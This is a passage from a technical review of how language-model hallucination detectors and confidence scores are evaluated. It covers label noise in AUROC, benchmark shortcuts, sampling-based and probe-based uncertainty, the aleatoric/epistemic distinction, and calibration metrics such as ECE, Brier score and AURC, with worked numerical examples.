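| Right | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.80 |
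| Wrong | Right | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Right | Right | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.576 + 0.004 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.71. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general formula:

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The formula is equivalent to one that Santilli and colleagues derive. It uses a standard model of faulty labels, described in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019), in which each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the detectors' order stays the same apart from sampling error. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), work from 2015 showed similarly that training to optimize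 AUROC on such labels has the same best solution as training on clean ones.

The values of a and b depend on both the quality of the criterion and the accuracy of the model. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers are right, a and b are both 0.1, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If 900 are right, the judge labels 180 answers wrong, but 90 of those are really right. This raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to about 0.01, and the same detector's measured AUROC is 0.65. A judge good enough for a weak model may therefore be too unreliable to test error detection on a strong one.

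Labelling errors are rarely spread evenly, because borderline answers are harder to mark. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied errors that become more likely as the true label becomes more uncertain. They proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, optimizing AUROC on the faulty labels still leads to the best ranking for the true ones. This result supports training on faulty labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a test with faulty labels will rank two imperfect detectors in the right order.

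### When the errors follow the score

The formula no longer holds if the criterion's errors fall on the answers that a detector already rates as less trustworthy. Suppose there are 400 answers, with 100 in each of four groups: short and right, short and wrong, long and right, and long and wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a detector that rates long answers as less trustworthy has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the criterion labels every short answer correctly but marks every long answer wrong.

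Suppose the group labelled right contains 100 short answers, the group labelled wrong contains 200 long answers and 100 short ones, and a third of the answers labelled wrong are really right. A detector that gives short answers higher confidence scores than long ones ranks every answer labelled right above the 200 long answers and ties it with the 100 short ones. Its observed AUROC is therefore (200 + 0.5 × 100)/300, or 0.83. If the labelling errors had been independent of length, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5, its value with correct labels. A detector that gives long answers higher scores would have an observed AUROC of 0.17, although it is no worse than the first at telling right answers from wrong ones.

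In the Mistral results on NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 92.2% of the answers wrong, but the judge labelled only 61.0% wrong. If the judge's total is about right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were correct. If ROUGE-L's errors were independent, even a perfect detector could then have scored no more than about 0.83. Perplexity scored 0.852 and length alone scored 0.934, so the errors cannot have been independent.

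Switching to a model judge reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps produce the confidence score, its mistakes may affect both the labels and the scores, inflating the result. They also suggest that writing style or vocabulary could have a similar effect when a model states its confidence in words. For instance, unusual words might lower a model's confidence and also make a correctness criterion more likely to reject a correct answer. These influences are harder to spot than length, and they recommend checking a judge against human annotators before using it on a new task.

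Another risk is that a detector trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's biases, which can raise its score when the same judge labels the test answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both the training and test answers for their detector. Lawal and colleagues used GREEN's labels to train one detector, ReXTrust, and to grade all nine detectors in their comparison. ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.930 on one model, where the next best detector had 0.595. Much of that lead may be real, because ReXTrust uses the model's internal activations, but some may come from learning GREEN's biases. Human labels for a sample of the test answers would help show how much.

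### One labelling procedure for many tasks

Detectors can't be compared fairly across studies that use different criteria, so Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet around a single labelling procedure. It covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, computer code and tool use. They first convert each item into a common format, with separate fields for the task, the context, the acceptable answers and, where available, known wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini then reads these with the model's response, writes a one-sentence reason, and chooses "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". Its prompt contains three worked examples, and it runs without random sampling so that its labels vary as little as possible. OpenHalDet then scores every detector on the same responses and labels.

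This removes one source of disagreement between studies, but the labels can still be wrong. Li and colleagues say that humans haven't certified the labels, and that the labels depend on the quality of the references. A correct answer may count as a hallucination if it is missing from the list of acceptable answers. The procedure also gives each response a single label, however long it is, because the researchers found it hard to define smaller units across such different tasks. A long summary with one unsupported detail can therefore get the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

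In one difficult worked example, the question is about the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f, and the acceptable answer is listed as "Unknown". The model's answer is that it doesn't have enough data. This could count as correct, but the judge is instructed to label it an abstention, which excludes it from the scoring. Because the same procedure is used for every detector, a questionable labelling decision affects all of their results.

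### Benchmarks that give away the label

A test can be misleading even when its labels are accurate, if the wording of an answer reveals its label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for this problem in six datasets, using 22 detection methods and 12 models. Four of the datasets put prewritten correct and hallucinated answers into the prompt instead of having the model write its own. If the hallucinated answers have a distinctive style, a detector can identify them by that style without measuring the model's uncertainty.

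As a check, the researchers built a baseline that uses only the text of the answers. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference, giving more weight to rare words. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used question-answering set. It reached 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers treat a detector's result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's on the same data.

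The baseline has an advantage over a real detector because it has access to the reference answer. Its score of 0.98 shows that a shortcut exists, but not that every detector uses it. SAPLMA, a detector trained on a model's internal activations, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. A direct test gives stronger evidence that a detector can rely on the shortcut. When the researchers reran their own detector on HaluEval with answers the model had written freely, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

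The results on the two datasets of freely written answers are harder to interpret. On HaluBench, the researchers' detector scored 0.915 and SAPLMA scored 0.911. The article puts the text baseline at about 0.50 for such data, but its detailed results give 0.77 on HaluBench, which makes the detectors' lead much smaller. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, the article says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Most detectors did perform near chance there, but the detailed results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

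On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.46 for the SAPLMA detector, slightly worse than guessing, while Li and colleagues report 0.70 to 0.78 across four models. The first study used expert annotations, and the second used GPT-4o-mini's labels for newly generated answers. The models and the versions of the detector also differed, so the labels are only one possible explanation for the gap. Scoring the same detector on the same answers with both sets of labels would show how much the labels matter.

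## Where confidence scores come from and what they mean

A confidence score can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, its repeated attempts at the question, its own assessment of the answer, or the activations inside its network. Researchers call all of these "confidence", but a score of 0.8 means something different in each case.

The choice of confidence score often depends on how much access the user has to the model. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that groups scores by the access they require. Comparing repeated answers works with any chat model but adds cost and delay. Some scores based on token probabilities add neither, but they work only if the model's provider exposes those probabilities. Scores computed from internal states require deeper access, usually through an open model or the developer's cooperation.

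| Score | Access needed | Extra work | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | A familiar falsehood |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers | A wrong answer that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for a weighted version | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings | A wrong answer that the model repeats |
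| Stated confidence | Text only | One more reply | An error stated with near-certainty |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One more reply | An error that the model also endorses when asked |
| Probe on internal states | Internal states and labelled examples | Training the probe | Errors on questions unlike the training examples |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the question and the text so far, and a decoding procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer y, with T tokens, to a question x is the product of these:

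p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The product of the token probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers, so testers often use other summaries. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the year in a date, with 0.30. The product is 0.27. Taking the tenth root to correct for length gives 0.88, which nearly hides the doubt about the year. The lowest token probability, 0.30, makes that doubt visible, but it would also be low for an unusual but harmless choice of word.

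These scores mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an opinion question on which a small model spread its probability over many phrasings of the same position. The scores can also be high for a false answer. If the training text often repeated a misconception, each word of it may be highly probable.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used one such method, called SliCK. It draws 16 answers, has a language model group them by meaning, discards refusals, and scores each answer by the share of the remaining answers that agree with it. If a model answered the marine mammal question ten times, with "falcon"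 six times, "sailfish" three times and "orca" once, "falcon" would have a confidence of 0.6.

Confidence scores based on the consistency of a model's answers work only if right answers tend to be more consistent than wrong ones. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this assumption into testable statements in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The most useful in practice is that a correct answer resembles the other answers to the same question more than an incorrect one does. They compared average similarities on eight datasets, covering question answering, summaries and database queries, and found that the hypothesis held widely. They point out that a difference in averages can still hide many individual questions where the pattern fails. Some of the link may also come from wording, because they measured similarity by shared words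 and judged correctness by a threshold on ROUGE-L, which also measures word overlap.

A better formula for measuring agreement between sampled answers would probably not help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) showed that many existing methods start from the same table, which records how strongly each answer implies each of the others. They trained a neural network to predict errors from this table, to estimate the best result possible. The best existing method always came close to the network's performance in tests with three open models and two sets of questions. A model that repeats a wrong answer produces much the same table as one that repeats a right answer, so no formula can tell them apart from the table alone.

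Answers from a second model add information that the table lacks. Xue and colleagues found that checking against a second model improved error detection, even when the second model was weaker than the first. To save money, they also designed a version that calls the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent with each other. This version accepts highly consistent answers without a check, so the second model can't help catch the errors that sampling misses.

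### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy summarizes how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

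For the ten answers about marine mammals, the calculation is:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine falcon | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sailfish | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Orca | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Clustering counts "orca" and "killer whale" as the same answer. Without it, ten different phrasings of one answer would score 2.30 instead of 0. This version needs only the answers' text. Another version uses token probabilities to weight the clusters, and the two performed similarly.

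Semantic entropy is a single value for the whole question, while each answer has its own agreement score. The falcon and orca answers have agreement scores of 0.6 and 0.1, but both come from a question with an entropy of 0.90. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If six of ten answers agree and the other four agree with one another, the entropy is 0.67. If the other four all differ, it is 1.23, even though the most common answer still has a share of 0.6.

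Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion, since some of the attempts succeed.

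The method does not detect errors that the model makes every time. If the model wrongly answered "falcon" all ten times, the entropy would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers. The method can also flag correct answers when it splits them into too many clusters. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method put them in separate clusters and flagged the answer.

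Long passages need more steps, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which parts of a person's life they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of the answers to each question, including the original claim, averaged across the questions. This score detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

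### Asking the model about its answer

A tester can also ask for a confidence score directly. Matta and colleagues had a model answer a question, then asked for the probability that its answer was correct and recorded the number. This is stated confidence. A related method shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of the next token:

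confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.20, which belongs to other tokens. Farquhar and colleagues used a version that also showed the model some alternative answers and a few worked examples.

The evidence on these scores is mixed. Xiao and colleagues cite one study that found stated confidence well calibrated in models trained on human feedback, and another that found models overconfident. In tests by Matta and colleagues, stated confidence and the probability of "True" were mostly close to the extremes. Both separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596, compared with 0.825 for agreement among samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that the probability of "True" became more useful as models grew, so results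 from small models may understate how well it works on the strongest ones.

In both methods, whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. If a model has learned that the falcon is a marine mammal, asking it to check the answer "falcon" is unlikely to reveal the error.

### Probes on internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the model calculates its token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers train it on hidden states from many answers that they have labeled right or wrong.

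Probes might catch errors that can't be detected from the text. Liang and colleagues point out that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how often each meaning appears, and that information can be lost at each step. When their model kept giving the same wrong answer to a math question, its hidden state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. This shows that such a signal can exist, though the example comes from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

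A probe has to learn the signal from labelled examples, and what it learns may not apply to new questions. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Sampled answers can vary for two reasons, both described in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025). A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question spreads its probability over many possibilities, while a model that has the knowledge may still give several valid answers if the question is ambiguous. The paper follows the usual terminology, calling the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and the variation that comes from the task or data aleatoric uncertainty.

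The distinction matters because more data can reduce some uncertainty but not all of it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that is uncertain in a language with little written text. More multilingual training data could reduce that uncertainty, but more records of past tosses won't help predict the next toss of a fair coin.

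The standard way to separate the two is to imagine many models that all fit the training data. If θ stands for the parameters of one such model, the total uncertainty about an answer y to a question x is

H[y | x] = E_θ[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, which counts as aleatoric. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and counts as epistemic. Two models answering a yes-or-no question show the difference:

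| | Model A's probability of "yes" | Model B's probability of "yes" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both certain, but opposed | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average probability of "yes" is 50% in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same. Semantic entropy estimates only that total, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

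The formula is hard to apply to language models because it requires a distribution of possible models, and training even a few large ones is very expensive. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that there is no practical way to estimate the mutual information at this scale, and uses an approximation based on variance instead.

### Why critics find the split unstable

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots and other language model agents, that the common definitions contradict each other. One of their examples resembles the second row of the table, where the only models left are certain but disagree with each other. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would say it is as high as possible. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible would say it is close to zero,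 because only two are left. A third group looks at how similar the question is to the training data, so they could not determine it from the table.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because researchers disagree about what it includes. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others disagree because a more flexible model could remove it.

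Estimates of the two quantities can also be almost identical in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Each kind of estimate did the other's task about as well as the estimate meant for it. This could mean that the estimates are poor rather than that the distinction is wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that even in a simple linear model, the two quantities affect each other and can't be separated into an exact sum.

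The type of uncertainty can change during a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer from the question alone. It becomes epistemic if the chatbot can ask which country the user means, and aleatoric again if the user doesn't know. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, the collection behind NQ-Open, are similarly ambiguous. Some of the uncertainty that detectors measure on NQ-Open may therefore come from the questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

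*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the formula's two terms are only estimates of how much uncertainty would remain with more data and how much would be removed, and that they can be far off. Suppose a model treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Its total uncertainty about the next toss is 0.69, which the formula splits into 0.50 aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic. Enough tosses would remove the whole 0.69 if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.19 is an average over all the biases the model considers possible, so it may be wrong for the actual coin.

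Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty and its usual definition cannot both hold in every case. In one illustration, there are two coins, one fair and the other with the same face on both sides, but nobody has seen which face. If all the training data are tosses of the fair coin, the uncertainty about the second coin is entirely epistemic by the usual measure. More tosses of the fair coin would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single toss of the second would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can depend on how the networks were trained rather than on what the data leave unknown.

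Some language model research uses "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in almost the opposite of their usual senses. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has a model sort wrong answers into "epistemic" errors, which it states confidently, and "aleatoric" errors, which it hedges. Under that scheme, "I don't have enough information" is a sign of aleatoric error, although most definitions would treat a lack of information as epistemic.

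### The case for keeping the distinction

Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms but ask researchers to state which definition they are using. They agree that the terms quickly convey what a method is for, and that the distinction still helps in choosing which examples to add to a training set. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise found that choosing training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall.

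There is also evidence that a model can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if it is built to do so. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic scores tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric scores were nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric scores tracked disagreement among human annotators, but only on datasets that recorded it. Many question-answering datasets store only a list of acceptable answers, so this approach would be hard to apply to them.

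Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose widening the idea instead. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce. The experiment might be asking the user a question, looking up a document or trying a different prompt. If C is the information it provides, the reducible uncertainty is

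H[Y | x] − E_C[H[Y | x, C]]

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers about the Harry Potter film give one country's release date and half give another's, so the entropy is 0.69. If the answers all agree once the user names a country, clarification can remove all of that entropy. A system could use the size of this reduction to decide whether to ask a follow-up question. But its designers have to think of the possible remedies in advance, and testing each one costs money.

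The formula also measures only how much the answers come to agree, and they can all agree and still be wrong. For example, an old magazine article could lead a model to answer "Tokyo" every time it is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held.

Other proposals drop the two-way split. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model picks its words. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision at hand and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. This is the variance when the choice is a single number scored by squared error, and the entropy when it is a set of probabilities scored by logarithmic loss. They add that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, because it reflects the model's own assumptions, which may be wrong.

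### Whether sampling frequency equals belief

Methods based on repeated answers assume that, at the settings used for the test, how often a model gives an answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Researchers seldom state this assumption, though Matta and colleagues do. The two may differ, because the variation between answers comes from random choices between tokens.

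How often a model gives an answer depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the first answer appears 84% of the time, and at 0 it always appears. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, so at most one of these figures can be its degree of belief. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

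If confidence scores are to be read as probabilities, they should obey the rules of probability. Matta and colleagues tested several of these rules, including:

- **Normalization.** The confidences in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1.
- **Conjunction.** For a question with two steps, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step, given the first.
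- **Entailment.** Confidence in the final answer should be no higher than confidence in the second step alone, once the tester has supplied the answer to the first.

For example, someone might ask where the director of a film was born, then name the director and ask where that person was born. The second question should be easier. In the main experiment, however, confidence based on agreement among samples was higher for the first kind of question in 31% of cases.

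Scores close to certainty did better on this test, breaking the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but that means little because a model that reports a confidence of 1.0 for everything never scores the full question higher than the second step. Such a model also passes the conjunction test, because 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0. The problem shows up in the normalization test, where stated confidences missed the required total of 1 by an average of 5.1, as would happen if a model gave six different answers and was nearly certain of each. Agreement scores pass the normalization test automatically, because they are shares of a single set of answers.

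The 31% figure is weaker evidence of incoherent beliefs than it seems. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are inconsistent or that sampling doesn't reveal them, and they argue that in either case the scores can't be used as probabilities. But a violation could also have two other explanations.

Naming the director gives the model new information. Suppose the model had wrongly attributed the film to a famous director whose birthplace it knew well, when the real director is obscure. It could then be more confident about the full question than about the second step, which names the real director, without breaking any rule of probability. Matta and colleagues assume that the way the dataset was built guarantees the entailment, but it holds only if the model already accepts the first answer.

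The other is chance. If a model's true rate of agreement were 75% on both questions, and the tester drew 16 answers to each, the full question would show the higher rate about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues found that drawing more answers didn't make inconsistencies disappear, but they checked differences between paraphrased questions rather than entailment.

The main result also comes from one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which the researchers also used to group the answers by meaning. They ran smaller tests on nine other models, with 200 questions per task, but report entailment results for only five of them. The violation rates ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of about 7 to 9 percentage points, which imply that only about 14 to 40 questions counted toward each model's rate.

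A score can break these rules and still rank answers well, as agreement among samples did in these tests. The violations matter when a system treats a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of being right.

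## How confidence scores are graded

Researchers grade calibration and discrimination with different metrics, so the choice of metric can decide which of two systems looks better.

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. System A gives every answer a confidence score of 0.60. System B gives its six correct answers 0.99 and its four wrong answers 0.91. System A's score matches its accuracy but doesn't help identify the errors. System B's scores are far too high for the wrong answers, but every wrong answer has a lower score than every correct one.

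### Four metrics applied to the same ten answers

In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. System A's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. System B gives the correct answer the higher score in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so System B would still have an AUROC of 1 if its scores were 0.02 and 0.01.

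Expected calibration error (ECE) checks the values. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy of bin b − average confidence of bin b|

System A's answers all fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. System B's answers all fall into the top bin, where accuracy is 0.60 but average confidence is 0.958, so its ECE is 0.358.

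The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For System A this is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. For System B it is (6 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.91²)/10 = 0.331. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the system reports c, its expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when c = p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

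The risk–coverage curve describes selective answering. For each possible threshold, coverage is the share of questions the system answers and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. System B can answer up to six questions with no errors. If it answers more, its risk rises to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and finally 4/10. System A's scores are all the same, so a threshold keeps either all ten answers or none. It could reach other levels of coverage only by dropping answers at random, which would leave the risk at 40% on average.

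The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve as one number. Averaging the risk over the ten possible levels of coverage gives an AURC of 0.40 for System A and 0.113 for System B. Some papers plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Liang and colleagues point out that the area under that curve is 1 − AURC.

| Metric | System A | System B | Better system | Decision it serves |
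|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B | Choosing a score for sorting answers, such as a queue for human review |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.358 | A | Deciding whether users can take a displayed probability at face value |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.331 | A | Choosing probabilities that people will use in many decisions with different costs |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.113 | B | Choosing a system that will withhold its doubtful answers |

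At a confidence threshold of 0.95, System B answers six questions, all correctly, and System A answers none. At a threshold of 0.60 or below, System A answers every question and gets four wrong. System B is therefore better for selective answering, but it is worse for someone who reads the confidence beside a single answer, because it reports 91% confidence for every mistake.

System B's problem is easier to repair. A developer who has labelled answers could change 0.99 to 1 and 0.91 to 0, which would bring both the ECE and the Brier score down to 0. No such change can help System A, since any new value would apply to right and wrong answers alike. This is a reason to give ranking more weight when choosing a score. However, the repair requires labelled answers to similar questions, and ten would be too few.

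The Brier score gives System B credit for its ranking, though not enough to put it ahead. To see this, group the answers that have the same confidence, and let a be the overall accuracy. The score then splits into three parts:

Brier = calibration term − separation term + a(1 − a)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The separation term is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For System A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24. For System B it is 0.331 − 0.24 + 0.24. System B's separation term is the largest possible at 60% accuracy, but its calibration term is larger because it gives wrong answers a confidence of 0.91.

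### What researchers report

Research on language models mostly uses ranking metrics. Of the 146 papers on correctness in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 report only these metrics, which measure how well a score sorts answers but not whether 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

Some papers have a good reason to omit calibration error. Semantic entropy, for example, is not a probability and can exceed 1, so a tester can't calculate its calibration error without first converting it. The omission matters more for stated confidence, which looks like a probability to readers. Liang and colleagues also found that papers often present ranking results as evidence of calibration, a mistake that System B illustrates.

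The same method sometimes scores best on both AUROC and calibration error. When Matta and colleagues tested methods on 1,500 factual questions, agreement among sampled answers had the best AUROC and the lowest calibration error. They used root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight because it squares them before averaging. The error was 0.251 for agreement, 0.700 for the probability of "True" and 0.778 for stated confidence.

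*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six hallucination detection methods on 600 responses from four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave the best AUROC, 0.688, but semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083. Semantic entropy was also one of three methods that gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to wrong ones, and it reached that ECE only after Cherif corrected the direction of its scores. A developer who looked only at the ECE would not know that the scores had needed correcting.

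### Why a score from one test may not match a score from another

All of these metrics depend on the test as well as on the confidence score, and one of the main reasons is that the share of wrong answers varies between tests. The effect is most direct in the Brier score. A system that always reports its overall accuracy, a, gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy but only 0.048 at 95%. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore good at 60% accuracy, but at 95% it is about twice as bad as reporting 95% confidence in every answer.

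Another ranking metric, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), summarizes what share of flagged answers are wrong as a detector flags more answers. Its chance level also varies, since it equals the error rate, as Liang and colleagues note. A result of 0.30 is six times chance if 5% of the answers are wrong, and below chance if 40% are.

AUROC, by contrast, doesn't change with the error rate as long as the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each keep the same spread. That makes it convenient for comparisons, but it can hide how useful a detector would be in practice. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

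| In 1,000 answers | 400 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | 60 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 84% | 14% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in both columns. In the second column, a reviewer would have to read about seven flagged answers to find one error. As models become more accurate, a detector with the same AUROC raises more false alarms for each error it catches.

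Pooling tests with different error rates can also raise the AUROC of a score that can't find errors within any of them. In Cherif's benchmark, the share of hallucinated responses differed 37-fold between subject areas. Suppose, with the same 37-fold difference, that 74 of 100 answers are wrong in one area and 2 of 100 are wrong in another. A score that gives every answer in the first area 0.3 and every answer in the second 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each area. Pooling the two areas raises the AUROC to 0.88, because most of the correct answers come from the second area and nearly all of the wrong ones from the first. Part of any pooled AUROC, including Cherif's 0.688, may therefore come from telling subjects apart.

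Calibration error also depends on the width of the bins. System B's ECE is 0.358 with ten bins and 0.370 with twenty, because the narrower bins separate 0.91 from 0.99. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a system gives five correct answers a confidence of 0.52 and five wrong answers a confidence of 0.58. With ten bins, all the answers share a bin with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is only 0.05 because underconfidence in the correct answers and overconfidence in the wrong ones mostly cancel. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.53.

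Very narrow bins can overstate calibration error. If every bin held a single answer, a perfectly calibrated system that always reported 0.60 would have an average gap of 0.48, because each answer is either right or wrong. Some researchers use adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in each bin so that none is nearly empty. The result also depends on the formula. With Matta and colleagues' twenty bins, System B has a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.576 and an ECE of 0.370 on the same answers. Calibration errors from different papers can't be compared unless the papers name the formula and the bins.

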